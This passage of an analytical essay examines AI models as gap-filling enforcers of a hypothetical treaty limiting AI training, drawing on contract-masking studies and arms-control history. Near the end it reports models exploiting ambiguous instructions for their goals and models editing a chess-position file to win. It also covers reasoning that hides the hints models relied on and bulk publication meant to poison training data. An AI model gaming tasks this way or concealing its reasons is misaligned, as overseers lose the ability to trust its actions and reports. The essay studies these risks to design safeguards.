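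Wrongly blocking B could also drive it out of the treaty. If the treaty is worth 200 to both states together and a wrongful block makes withdrawal 20% more likely, *L*₂ rises from 4 to 44. The threshold for blocking the training becomes 44/80, or 55%, and the enforcer now permits it. But A may also leave if the enforcer wrongly lets B train. Adding 40 to *L*₁ for that risk lowers the threshold to about 37%, and the enforcer blocks the training again. The verdict has changed twice because of guesses about how two governments would react, which is a good reason to distrust a precise answer here. Posner himself warned against forcing the analysis into "a quantitative straitjacket".

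An enforcer can be lost this way even if no state formally withdraws. The United States halted the WTO's Appellate Body after complaining for well over a decade that WTO rulings were undermining its trade remedies, as Wolff (2022) recounts in *Restoring Binding Dispute Settlement*. A state may also be just as angry about a correct ruling, and the formula omits this drawback of blocking.

Yet if the enforcer counts withdrawal as a harm, it rewards threats. B can raise *L*₂ by announcing that it will leave if the enforcer stops its training run, and A can raise *L*₁ in the same way. The rule also treats B's plan as given, whereas in Maggi and Staiger's model B chooses its plan knowing how the enforcer behaves. If B knows that the enforcer permits sealed data up to a probability of 80%, it will design projects with a probability of 79%. A and B can reduce both problems by fixing the two losses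 for each type of conduct in an annex, before either state has a project to defend, and by requiring a deposit from any state whose project falls just below the threshold.

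## Experiments on machines that fill gaps

A and B can apply an error threshold only if they know how often real models fill gaps wrongly. The best evidence comes from work on contracts, where Arbel and Hoffman found a way to create gaps with known answers.

### Hiding a clause

Researchers who test an interpreter usually have no correct answers to compare its answers with, because nobody can check what the parties to an incomplete contract would have written. Arbel and Hoffman took signed contracts and hid a clause the parties had negotiated. Readers saw the rest of the contract and a dispute that the hidden clause would settle, then chose among four outcomes. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

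They started with three contracts from American court files and invented a dispute for each. In the first, a rapper cancels a show after a fall, and the talent agency that arranged it wants its commission. The hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission unless its own gross negligence had stopped the show. In the second, an injured worker hires a law firm and settles with his employer a day later without telling the firm. The hidden clause still entitled the firm to its full percentage. In the third, a tea company tells its supplier that it expects to need 110,000 extra bottles and then refuses to take them. The hidden clause required the company to pay for bottles produced on the basis of a forecast.

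Arbel and Hoffman's readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six AI models, each run twenty times. The public chose the right outcome 55% of the time, the students did slightly better, and the lawyers and judges reached nearly 60%, but the differences between these three groups were not statistically significant. The models scored 88% overall, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

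This lead is large, but the contracts sometimes stated the answer. For example, another section of the rapper's contract said that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. Only 32% of the public chose the right outcome in that case, while the leading models scored above 90%. The test therefore partly measured whether a reader could find a relevant sentence elsewhere in a long document and use it. An enforcer needs that skill, but a treaty with such a sentence about data generation would have a much smaller gap.

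Readers who chose the right outcome then answered a question about the details of the hidden clause. About 26% of the human readers got both questions right, compared with 54% of the models and 6.25% for random guessing. In the bottle case, the models correctly found in 84 runs that the tea company had to pay, but they never chose the right price. The hidden clause let the supplier charge either the current market price or the cost of materials and storage, but in 81 of those runs the model chose the contract price, which appears in the contract's first section. An enforcer could similarly find a breach correctly but apply the wrong penalty.

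### Usual terms and unusual ones

A model could score well just by knowing what such contracts usually contain. To test this, Arbel and Hoffman gave the models the disputes but only the titles of the three contracts. They also rewrote each contract to favour the other side. In a larger study, they hid one clause in each of 119 commercial contracts, nearly all filed with the US securities regulator in 2025 and 2026.

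| Test | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three original contracts | 88% |
| The same disputes without the contracts | 68% |
| Contracts rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| 119 further contracts | 87% |
| Those where the hidden clause matched the usual default | 93.6% |
| Those where it reversed the usual default | 59.8% |

Withholding the contract did not lower the models' accuracy in the disputes over bottles and legal fees, but in the rapper's case accuracy fell to just above chance. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the language of the particular contract.

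The models scored 59.8% on clauses that reversed the usual terms. A model that only recited usual terms would have scored close to zero on these clauses, so the models were clearly drawing on the text, but they were wrong about two in five. The figures are rough because an AI model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual ones, and Arbel and Hoffman treat the result as suggestive.

Memorisation probably does not explain the high scores. Two of the models have published training cut-offs, and companies filed 112 of the 119 contracts after those dates. Both models did as well on those 112 as on the full set.

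The errors were concentrated in a few contracts. Fifteen of the 119 produced about three-quarters of them, and all six models missed the same five. Each of the five clauses reversed a convention, such as one that let a company sublicense its rights to anyone without the owner's consent. If every model had a 13% chance of error on every contract and the errors were independent, the expected number of contracts that all six missed would be

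119 × 0.13⁶ ≈ 0.0006.

On two of the five, all six models even chose the same wrong outcome.

Arbel and Hoffman also asked models a yes-or-no question about who should win in disputes under 145 contracts. For the disputes that models mostly got wrong without the contract, seeing it raised accuracy from 26% to 49%, which is still no better than chance.

### From contracts to treaties

The lack of comparable treaties would probably lower a model's accuracy. The models got 98% of the hidden clauses right in promissory notes, which are highly standardised, but only 61% in indemnification agreements, which companies negotiate more individually. A treaty limiting AI training is probably more like an indemnification agreement.

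A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a share *r* of a treaty's missing terms would reverse the usual default, and the models did as well on them as on contracts, their accuracy would be

93.6% × (1 − *r*) + 59.8% × *r*.

The overall score of 87% corresponds to an *r* of about 18%. If half of a treaty's missing terms were unusual, accuracy would fall to about 77%. The error rate would then be about 23%, more than twice the 10% at which B starts to test the enforcer in the earlier example. Accuracy may be even lower, because a model needs to have seen many similar deals to know what is usual.

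The other difference, which matters more for A and B, is that the parties to the contracts had agreed on every hidden clause. The study therefore did not test deliberate silences, as Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge. The answer sheet for the three contracts also had no option for "the parties never agreed on this", so a model that confidently filled every gap could get a perfect score, although A and B would consider that a serious fault in an enforcer.

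The study is more encouraging about oversights. If A and B had forgotten to specify when each state must report its total computing, a model might work out a sensible date from the inspection schedule and other deadlines. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that researchers could use their method on treaties. They warn that a written clause may leave traces elsewhere in the document, such as cross-references, that a term that was never written would not. But parties tend to write down what isn't obvious, so the terms they leave out may be easier to guess. Arbel and Hoffman don't know which effect is larger.

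### Asking the same question differently

Several critics doubt that a model's reading of a legal text is stable enough to rely on. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) make two objections to earlier experiments in which lawyers and judges asked models to interpret texts. The first is a reliability gap, meaning that small changes to the question or the system can reverse the answer. The second is an epistemic gap, meaning that even a consistent answer may measure the wrong thing. They compare this to surveying people who eat breakfast cereal to find the temperature of the sun, where even a large and careful survey would establish only what those people believe.

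*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of reliability, gave fifteen models 138 scenarios based on insurance contracts and asked about each in nine ways. In one scenario, a policy covers "car accessories", and the driver claims for a navigation system damaged in an accident. Some versions of the question swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", others asked whether the driver was *not* covered, and others offered two lettered options. These slight changes could produce very different conclusions. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 native English speakers who had judged the same scenarios.

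These scenarios test ambiguous words more than gaps, and the method may exaggerate the problem. Purushothama and colleagues measured the probability that a model's first word would be yes or no, so the model could not reason before answering. Arbel and Hoffman cite research in which such probabilities did not match the model's written answer more than 60% of the time. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also argues that sensitivity to wording may partly result from how researchers evaluate models. However, Purushothama and colleagues found their measure more robust than answers they had extracted by hand from the models' full text.

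The law professor Jonathan Choi tested wording on a larger scale. He generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions and found considerable sensitivity to wording. In reply, Arbel and Hoffman used Choi's figures to calculate how often the verdict of one model, GPT-4.1, changed. It changed in at most 3% of the paraphrases for two of the questions, in 2% to 9% for another, and in between 28% and 52% for the remaining two. They point out that Choi took all five questions from hard appeal cases.

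That reply works for ordinary contract disputes but is less reassuring for A and B. States will bring an enforcer the questions they disagree about most, which are the ones where wording matters. Even a low rate of change is a problem if a state may choose the wording. If a verdict changes in 1.8% of 2,000 paraphrases, 36 of them produce the other answer, and B needs only one. This is another reason for a choice-of-model clause to specify the question.

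Arbel and Hoffman also argue that human judgment varies just as much. In one part of Choi's study, a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer, while the models' answers were about 20 to 24 points away. Arbel and Hoffman describe the models' spread as smaller, though the figures look roughly equal. The comparison is a fair reason not to hold machines to a standard that people fail. But B could try out a question on a private copy of the enforcer, which a litigant cannot do with a judge.

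Their own results are also somewhat unstable. In the yes-or-no study, they asked each question twice, once asking whether one party should win and once whether the other should. The two answers were consistent only about 85% of the time. An enforcer with this weakness might reject A's complaint that B had breached the limit and also reject B's request for a ruling that it had complied.

Using the same wording does not guarantee the same answer. Arbel and Hoffman cite a study in which accuracy varied by up to 15% across repeated runs of identical prompts, even with settings that should have made the output identical. If A and B each keep a sealed copy of the enforcer, the two copies could give different answers to the same question. The treaty would need to specify the hardware and software as well, or settle the answer by a vote across several runs.

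Grimmelman and colleagues had argued that no experiment could show a model's reading to be correct, because legal meaning has no accessible answer key. The masking study answers this epistemic objection well where the parties had agreed on something, because the hidden clause serves as the answer key. A deliberate silence has no such clause, so the objection still stands for A and B.

Brandon Waldon and colleagues, whom Arbel and Hoffman quote, found that a user can easily word a question so that a language model confirms the user's own bias. *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) argues that private interests shape language models and make them unreliable arbiters. This concern is greater for a treaty than for a contract, since a company in A may have trained the model that judges B. B would reasonably want to test the model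 by swapping the two states' roles in sample disputes and checking whether the answers reverse too.

### An AI judge in a war-crimes appeal

In other experiments, models decide a whole case. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. Eric Posner is the son of Richard Posner, the judge whose formula appeared earlier. The experiment had four versions, which varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

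According to Arbel and Hoffman, changing the defendant shifted the share of federal judges who upheld the lower court by 45 percentage points, while the precedent had no detectable effect. GPT-4o instead followed precedent and ignored sympathy for the defendant, as law students had done in the same experiment. Mousicos (2025), in *Study*, reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in more than 90% of cases, compared with 85% for the students.

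Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) reports that the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

They regard this as a weakness, because experienced judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. They argue, in a passage quoted by Norton and Rapoport (2025), that GPT must be a worse judge than the professionals unless law students are better judges too. This isn't very convincing, because experienced judges may be better than students overall and still be wrong to let a defendant's character influence a question of law. Norton, a bankruptcy judge, says she would "hold [her] nose" and create a bad precedent if the law compelled her to.

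For a treaty, indifference to sympathy is mostly an advantage. A would not want B to win because its delegation told a moving story about its scientists. But the file in this experiment contained a precedent to follow, and a gap may have none. A model's strong tendency to follow rules doesn't predict what it will do without one, so A and B can learn little from the result about data generation.

The instructions that failed may matter more. Suppose states A and B write a clause that tells the enforcer to consider hardship when it fills a gap. A model like GPT-4o might mention the hardship in its ruling but decide exactly as it would have without the clause. Newer models may follow such an instruction better, but the two states should check by running the same cases with and without the clause and seeing whether any verdict changes.

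Posner described another experiment in an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made legal or factual errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. This is good evidence for residual clauses that send the enforcer to another body of law, as the UN sales convention does in its second step, because there are rules for finding the right law even when the treaty has none on the disputed point.

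Posner also warned that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its decision. Arbel and Hoffman cite a supporting experiment in which researchers planted hints in questions and checked whether reasoning models mentioned the hints they had relied on. In most settings, the models mentioned them less than 20% of the time. A and B therefore can't rely on the enforcer's report to learn which purpose it used to fill a gap. They would have to change the stated purpose and see whether the ruling changed.

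### How to test for deliberate silence

Researchers seem to have tested language models much less on treaties than on contracts. *Large Language Models and International Law* surveys the risks and rewards of using these models in the field and calls for more empirical research. For A and B, the most useful experiment would test whether a model can tell a deliberate silence from an oversight.

Researchers could inexpensively repeat the masking study with a fifth option, that the parties had reached no agreement on the point. In addition to the contracts with hidden clauses, they could include contracts whose negotiators had tried and failed to agree on a term. If a model still predicted a term for most of these added contracts, it would be filling gaps that it should leave alone.

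A fuller test would use treaties with good negotiating records. Historians who had not seen the models' answers would identify questions that the delegates raised and abandoned, and questions that nobody raised. Researchers would give each model the treaty alone, and then the treaty with its record. Both times, they would prompt it to explain why the text is silent before proposing a rule. Comparing the two answers would show how much the record helps.

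A model tested on real treaties may already have read about them. It could know from a textbook that the delegates to the UN sales convention failed to agree on an interest rate, and would not need to infer it. Staged negotiations would avoid this problem. Researchers could give pairs of negotiators secret instructions that made agreement on one question possible for some pairs and impossible for others, and omit the question from a third group's instructions. They could then check the transcripts to confirm why each silence arose. If each side also wrote its own minutes, researchers could measure how easily a slanted or planted record misleads the model.

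Researchers should report the two kinds of mistake separately, because a single accuracy score could hide the one that matters. Suppose a treaty has 100 silences, of which 20 are deliberate and 80 are oversights, and the enforcer classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It recognises 18 of the deliberate silences but also classifies 8 oversights as deliberate, so 31% of its 26 findings of deliberate silence are wrong, and it leaves open 8 gaps that both states would have been glad to close. It treats the other 2 deliberate silences as oversights and fills them, imposing terms that at least one of the states had refused.

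## How states would exploit each default

States that know an enforcer's default can arrange their projects, their paperwork or the timing of a dispute so that the default favours them, even if the enforcer classifies every silence correctly. In Maggi and Staiger's model, by contrast, a state can attempt a breach or bring an unfounded complaint, but it gains from either only when the court errs.

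States have exploited the permissive default the longest. A state shifts to activities the treaty doesn't cover, then refuses to amend the treaty. Two arms control agreements show how this works.

### Cruisers after the Washington treaty

In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a naval conference in Washington by proposing that the great powers scrap much of their battle fleets. Britain, the United States and Japan would keep battleships in the ratio 10:10:6 and start no new ones for ten years. Hughes wanted similar ratios for smaller warships, but that part of the plan failed, as Hall (1982) describes in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*. David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, argued that Britain's trade routes required a large number of cruisers (fast ships, smaller than battleships, that scouted and protected trade),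 however many other navies had. The French government had accepted a low battleship quota, and to placate its navy it told its delegates to support Britain in refusing limits on smaller ships.

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* confirms that the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers. Such a limit seemed unnecessary because most navies had more small ships left over from the First World War than they needed, and nobody was competing to build them.

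Rivalry then moved to cruisers. Navies that could no longer order battleships ordered cruisers close to the maximum size. The first American ones, the Pensacola class, carried ten 8-inch guns each. Hall counts 63 British cruisers built or under construction in 1926, totalling 380,670 tons, and 40 American ones totalling 334,560 tons. In a February 1927 message to Congress, reproduced in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Herrick)*, President Coolidge said that every nation had been at "complete liberty" to build cruisers. He did not believe that a race had begun, but he noted that some powers had started large programmes and that people in several countries were calling for new ships because others were building them. He also said that all the signatories had faithfully kept the treaty, which was true, since they could exploit this silence without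 breaching it.

Closing the gap took until 1930. In 1926, an American admiral reported that Beatty would now accept the Washington ratios for every type of ship, except that Japan should have less than 60% of Britain's cruisers. But at a conference in Geneva the next year, the Americans proposed a limit of around 250,000 tons that suited the cruisers they planned to buy, according to Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog. The British wanted many lighter ships, and the conference failed. The London treaty of 1930 divided cruisers into heavy and light classes with separate limits. According to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, this was a way to let each navy build more of the type it wanted. France and Italy did not accept those limits.

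A state that secures a gap in a treaty can't be sure that it will be the one to benefit. Britain asked for a silence that allowed large cruisers, and five years later it was trying to restrict them.

### The SS-19

The other case comes from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Interim Agreement of May 1972, part of SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. American planners were particularly worried about the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile. *SALT II*, a history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, explains the fear that a couple of hundred big, accurate missiles with several warheads each could destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

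The agreement therefore banned converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for modern "heavy" ones. According to a summary by The Aerospace Corporation (2021), the aim was to prevent the Soviets from replacing older missiles with ones like the SS-9. The parties also agreed not to increase the dimensions of their silos significantly, which they took to mean by more than 10–15%.

But they never defined "heavy". The Soviet delegation maintained that a definition was unnecessary. On the last day of the talks, the Americans announced their own, under which a missile was heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service. The Soviets made clear that they disagreed. Strictly speaking, the problem was an undefined word, but the missing size limit worked like a deliberate gap.

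The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which could carry six warheads and was much larger than the SS-11 it replaced. A silo's volume grows with the square of its diameter, so a silo that is 15% wider has 32% more room, and one that is also 15% deeper has 52% more. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979), the Americans had not expected so large a missile to fit into a slightly enlarged SS-11 silo, and the SS-19 "circumvented the safeguards" they thought they had obtained.

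The United States raised the matter in early 1975 in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments privately discussed compliance, but it did not allege a breach. A State Department report in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) concedes that the SS-19 was not a violation. However, a list in the CIA's archive puts the missile first among Soviet "violations and circumventions" of the agreement. The State Department had the better legal argument, since a state cannot bind another to a definition that the other has rejected.

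The SALT II treaty of 1979 defined a heavy missile by its launch weight and the payload it could deliver. The text in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* also limits the growth of a silo's volume to 32%, which is what a 15% increase in diameter produces. But the negotiators drew the line at the heaviest light missile then in service, the SS-19. The definition came seven years late and still permitted that missile, which had prompted the American complaint.

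The United States had also benefited from a silence in SALT I, which did not limit the number of warheads on a missile. The Americans were ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. But the agreement also left both sides free to modernise, and once the Soviets had learned to put several warheads on a missile, their bigger missiles could carry more.

### Moving work into the silence

B could follow the same sequence as the Soviet Union. It would refuse to define "training run", sign the treaty, and then shift its computing into data generation. When A proposed an amendment, B would prolong the discussion until it had generated the data, then offer a definition under which everything it had done was lawful.

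B could also move the work to someone the treaty doesn't cover. *Treaty-Following AI* covers agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents to later research. If the treaty between A and B had the same scope, a company in B could generate the data and sell it to B's government.

One way A can limit this is to treat B's refusal as evidence about its plans. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence advised analysts to study Soviet negotiating tactics for hints about the weapons Moscow was trying to protect. If B fights a definition harder than its current plans would justify, it may have bigger plans. A can't be sure, because B might only be protecting a secret about how it trains models, but A should still ask for something in return.

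An expiry date also gives B a reason to negotiate. SALT I's limits on launchers were due to last five years, so the Soviets had to negotiate again if they wanted limits on American forces to continue. Under a treaty of unlimited duration, B can refuse to negotiate and the limits stay in force.

A and B could also set a loose cap on the unregulated activity without agreeing whether it counts. The 10,000-ton limit stopped navies from building battleships and calling them cruisers, though it did not stop the cruiser competition. B might accept a ceiling of 10 × 10^26 operations on data generation because it would leave room for B's whole plan, and A would at least know the worst case.

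### Planting a purpose

If the enforcer fills gaps from the treaty's purpose, the side that wants stricter limits has more to gain. Suppose A proposes a preamble in which the parties wish "to limit all computing that contributes to dangerous capabilities". B's delegates may accept the phrase because a preamble imposes no duties. A's delegates then say in their speeches that the limit covers every stage of development. Two years later, A cites the preamble and the speeches to argue that the enforcer should count B's data, a rule A could not get in the negotiations.

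Sometimes a state doesn't need to plant useful language in a treaty because it is already there. The preamble to the *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), the Washington naval treaty, lists reducing "the burdens of competition in armament" as one of the treaty's aims. An enforcer could have used that phrase to justify counting cruisers toward the treaty's limits, even though Britain and France had refused to limit them.

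The United States tried to use the negotiating record in a similar way with its statement about heavy missiles. Its delegation had failed to get a definition into the treaty text, so it put one in the statement. The US government later admitted that the statement did not bind the Soviet Union, but an enforcer that gave some weight to everything in the record might still have ruled against the SS-19.

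AI makes it easy for a state to fill the negotiating record with evidence for its preferred reading. State A's agents could write thousands of pages of position papers and worked examples and file them with the conference secretariat. State B would then have to answer each one or risk having its failure to object taken as consent. The parties can prevent this by agreeing that only documents signed by both count as evidence of purpose, and that an unanswered statement proves nothing. But the enforcer would then lose much of the evidence it needs to recognise a deliberate silence. A short joint list of the questions the parties failed to settle would replace most of that evidence, and neither delegation could add to it alone.

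### Planting legal sources

States could also try to influence the model itself. *Large Language Models and International Law*, by the law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, warns that a model's answers about the law may depend more on how much text supports a view than on who wrote it. Deeks and Hollis suspect, without data to prove it, that ChatGPT's answers on human rights favour the views of campaign groups and scholars, who publish more than governments do. If people come to treat such answers as the law, states will have a reason to publish their preferred readings in bulk to get them into the training data.

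Something like this may already be happening with news. Researchers have described a network of pro-Russian websites, known as Pravda, that publishes enormous numbers of articles in many languages but attracts few human readers. Some think the articles are meant mainly for the software that collects text for AI companies. In some tests, chatbots repeated the network's false claims fairly often, but in others they did so rarely, and mostly on obscure subjects with few better sources.

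Even the more reassuring result is a problem for A and B, because little has been written about whether a training limit covers data generation. If there are fifty independent articles on the question, institutes in B could publish five hundred more. The same effort would barely affect what a model has learned about the ban on torture.

Asking the model where its view came from won't reveal the planting. When Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT how it identified rules of customary law, it gave the textbook method of examining what states do and whether they feel obliged to do it. In a separate conversation, its answer was that it predicts likely words from patterns in its training and does not evaluate such evidence. A better test would compare the enforcer with an older model whose training data ends before the negotiations began. If the two give different answers about data generation, and no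 new treaty or ruling explains the change, A should look at what was published between the two models' training cutoffs. The comparison would miss planting that began before the older model's cutoff.

Deeks and Hollis mention another possible safeguard, a model that the United Nations builds from its own documents, but they point out that states could try to influence it through the documents they submit. A and B could more easily agree on a fixed library that the enforcer must cite. The library would limit the arguments available to the enforcer, but its choice among them would still depend on what it learned from other material.

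### Keeping the facts unclear

If an enforcer abstains when in doubt, the state that benefits from inaction has a reason to create doubt. B could alternate between training and data generation every few minutes, so that the logs showed a single job with no obvious boundary between the two. It could also have the model answer customers' questions in between.

The SALT I record shows how easily doubt arises, whether or not anyone intends it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's documents describe a new type of silo that the Soviets began building in 1973. If the silos were for missiles, they broke the agreement. The Soviets said they were launch-control centres, but the Americans did not accept this explanation until early 1977. In 1973 and 1974, a Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles in flight. It could have been making measurements for the test range, which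 was legal, or helping to turn the system into a missile defence, which was not. The activity stopped shortly after the Americans raised the question, so the two sides did not have to settle what the radar had been doing.

The Americans caused doubt too. During construction work, they had long covered their silos with shelters of 300 or 700 square feet, but in 1973 they began using ones of about 2,700. They said the shelters kept out the weather, while the Soviets said the shelters hid the silos from satellites. The United States cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979, and SALT II then prohibited any shelter that impeded verification.

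That ban is a good model because it removed a source of doubt without requiring either side to prove the other's motive. A and B could similarly require separate logs and separate machines for training and data generation. They also need a deadline after which a question goes to a human panel, since the four years it took to identify the Soviet silos would be far too long for a training run.

States A and B could go further and treat unexplained computing as prohibited. But A could then stall B's ordinary projects by asking one technical question after another. A would therefore have to specify what evidence would satisfy it and accept that evidence if B supplies it.

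### Choosing when to ask

A standstill preserves any lead a state already has, so it also rewards careful timing. If A plans to generate data too, it should finish its own run before asking the enforcer whether data generation counts.

Japan similarly hurried the battleship Mutsu into commission in October 1921, a few weeks before Hughes proposed at the Washington conference to scrap ships still under construction. The American plan listed the Mutsu as unfinished, but Japan insisted that it was complete, and kept it. Britain and the United States then each obtained two newer ships in place of older ones. Beatty also saw that a pause in building would affect the navies differently. Hall reports that he feared Britain's ageing fleet would be inferior to the American one in almost every respect after ten years without new battleships. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, overruled Beatty.

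A freeze protects a lead only in what it freezes. SALT I limited the United States to 1,054 land-based long-range missiles and the Soviet Union to 1,618. According to the OSD Historical Office, the Americans accepted the smaller number because their missiles were more accurate and carried more warheads. Since the agreement did not freeze those advantages, the Soviets could work to erode them. If the enforcer stops B from generating data, B will probably have its engineers work on better training methods, and the standstill may protect A's lead less than A expected.

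A catch-up allowance would remove most of the incentive to ask late. If A has already used 3 × 10^26 operations to generate data, B may use the same amount before the standstill applies to it. A would gain nothing by finishing first, unless it had kept part of its run out of the logs. The rule would permit more data generation than a strict standstill, but A would have little basis to object, since B would only be matching A's use.

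### Making the other side claim

Under the pro-defendant default, a state does better if the other state has to ask for enforcement. In the treaty on computing time, A has to supply B with 50,000 GPU-hours a month if B claims its share, but 150,000 if A claims its inspections. Being the defendant is therefore worth 100,000 GPU-hours a month to either state, and the roles aren't settled until one of them stops performing.

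A would act first by supplying nothing. B could claim, but it might do better to shut out A's inspectors and wait. Each month it waits, B forgoes the 50,000 GPU-hours it could have got by claiming. If A gives in after a year, B has forgone 600,000 GPU-hours, which it recovers after six months at the higher share. A can similarly calculate how long it can do without inspections. Both may reasonably decide to wait, and neither benefits from the treaty in the meantime.

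The state that can hold out longer has the advantage, and that is usually the one with more computing power of its own. States would also exaggerate their positions before signing. If B had demanded 40% instead of 15%, A would have to give up 400,000 GPU-hours in exchange for inspections, unless the enforcer found the demand unreasonable.

A and B can mostly prevent this by requiring each state to perform the undisputed part of its obligations from the first day. A had offered 5%, so it supplies 5%, and B admits the inspectors. Either may still argue for a different share, but neither can stop performing to become the defendant. This fix is unavailable for the training limit because B becomes the defendant just by generating data, so the exploit is the same as under the permissive default.

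### Withholding permission

If the treaty prohibits whatever it doesn't list, states will fight over the list. Before signing, each state will try to include the methods it already uses. Later, when B invents a new method and needs an exemption, A can refuse, demand a concession on something unrelated, or ask for so many details that it learns how the method works.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, has a similar problem with admitting members. It decides by consensus, and China has held up India's application since 2016. China says it objects because India has not joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. That may well be sincere, but the two countries are also rivals. An AI enforcer, like any outsider, would struggle to tell a principled refusal from a strategic one.

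A state can also claim that its activity was on the list all along. The ABM Treaty allowed test radars only at existing test ranges and at others the parties agreed on. Just before the negotiations ended, the Americans gave the Soviets a list of the existing ranges as they understood them. The Soviets neither confirmed nor denied that it was complete. In 1975 the Soviets installed a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, which was not on the list, and said that a range had existed there when the treaty was signed. An older radar at the site partly supported this claim. The Americans did not think the new radar mattered strategically, and they settled for a Soviet acknowledgement that Kamchatka and one other site were the only ranges.

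A and B should therefore both sign the list, and treat a refusal to confirm an entry as a reason not to sign the treaty. Every exemption should also apply to both states, so that A has less reason to block a method it might want to use itself. This helps least when A is so far ahead that it does not need new methods. B then has to rely on outside experts and a deadline, as in the closed clause.

### Machines that look for loopholes

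Most of these tactics require somebody to notice an opportunity, and experiments suggest that AI models are good at this. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin gave models a goal and then an ambiguous instruction that conflicted with it. The stronger models often chose a reading that served their goal. Those that did so discussed both the ambiguity and the conflict in their reasoning, so they had not simply misunderstood the instruction.

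Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky behaviour in AI, told models that year to win at chess against a much stronger program. Some of them edited the file that stored the position of the pieces. Their instructions had not mentioned the file, so these models in effect applied the permissive default. Most people would call this cheating, but an enforcer that checked only for an express prohibition would have found no rule against it.

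The closest experiment to a treaty used American tax law. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme tested whether models could check tax-avoidance strategies, complete partial ones and invent new ones. One model produced a strategy that was entirely new. Tax law, like a treaty, attracts well-paid people who look for gaps, and they have searched it for decades, so finding even one more is impressive. But a tax loophole has a measurable payoff, while the value of a gap in a treaty on training depends on how much it helps a model and how the other state reacts.

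The tax study expresses the hope that tax agencies will use such models to find loopholes before taxpayers do. Treaty drafters could do the same. Deeks and Hollis had ChatGPT draft a treaty to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. When they gave the draft back to it a few days later, it suggested improvements without being asked, including a clearer definition of "direct human control" and a sharper line between defence systems, where the draft allowed AI, and nuclear command, where it did not. These two suggestions were sensible and concerned places where a state would look for a loophole. However, this was only one draft, and nobody then searched the improved version for remaining loopholes.

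States looking for gaps to exploit have an advantage over the drafters trying to close them. Suppose a draft has 50 gaps and a review finds 90% of them. Five remain, and B needs only one useful gap. B may miss the same five if it uses the same model as the drafters, but it can keep searching with newer models for years after signature. Regular reviews would help, provided the treaty lets the parties act on the findings without giving a veto to the state that benefits from a gap.

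Each delegation will also search the draft for gaps before signing, and has no reason to report one it would like to use. The two states could hire a joint team to look for ways to exploit the draft and report its findings to both. In 1979 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended a one-sided version, with outside technical experts inventing ways for the Soviets to cheat based on roughly what the Soviets were likely to know about American intelligence. A joint team could work in the same way, although neither state would tell it everything.

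The negotiators in 1922 knew they had left cruisers out, and the Americans in 1972 complained about the missing definition on the day they signed, so a better search for gaps would not have prevented the cruiser race or the SS-19. Models can help drafters close gaps that are oversights, but when a silence is deliberate, they can at most show each side how the other could exploit it. That may persuade one side to hold out for an answer.

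### The exploits compared

| Default | How a state exploits it | Likely beneficiary | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Moves work into the silence and blocks amendments | The state with more spare computing, at least at first | A loose cap on the unregulated activity and an expiry date |
| Purposive gap-filling | Plants helpful phrases in the preamble, the record or the model's training data | The side that wanted stricter limits, or the one that publishes more | Count only jointly signed documents, and compare the enforcer with older models |
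| Abstention | Makes the facts hard to establish | Whichever side gains if nothing changes | Separate logs and machines, with a deadline for referral to people |
| Standstill | Finishes its own project, then raises the question | The leader, if the freeze covers what it leads in | A catch-up allowance and an end date |
| Pro-defendant default | Stops performing so that the other side must claim | The state that can wait longer | Both perform the undisputed part from the start |
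| Ban on whatever is not listed | Refuses or delays exemptions for a rival | The state whose methods are already on the list | Exemptions that apply to both, decided by outsiders within a fixed time |
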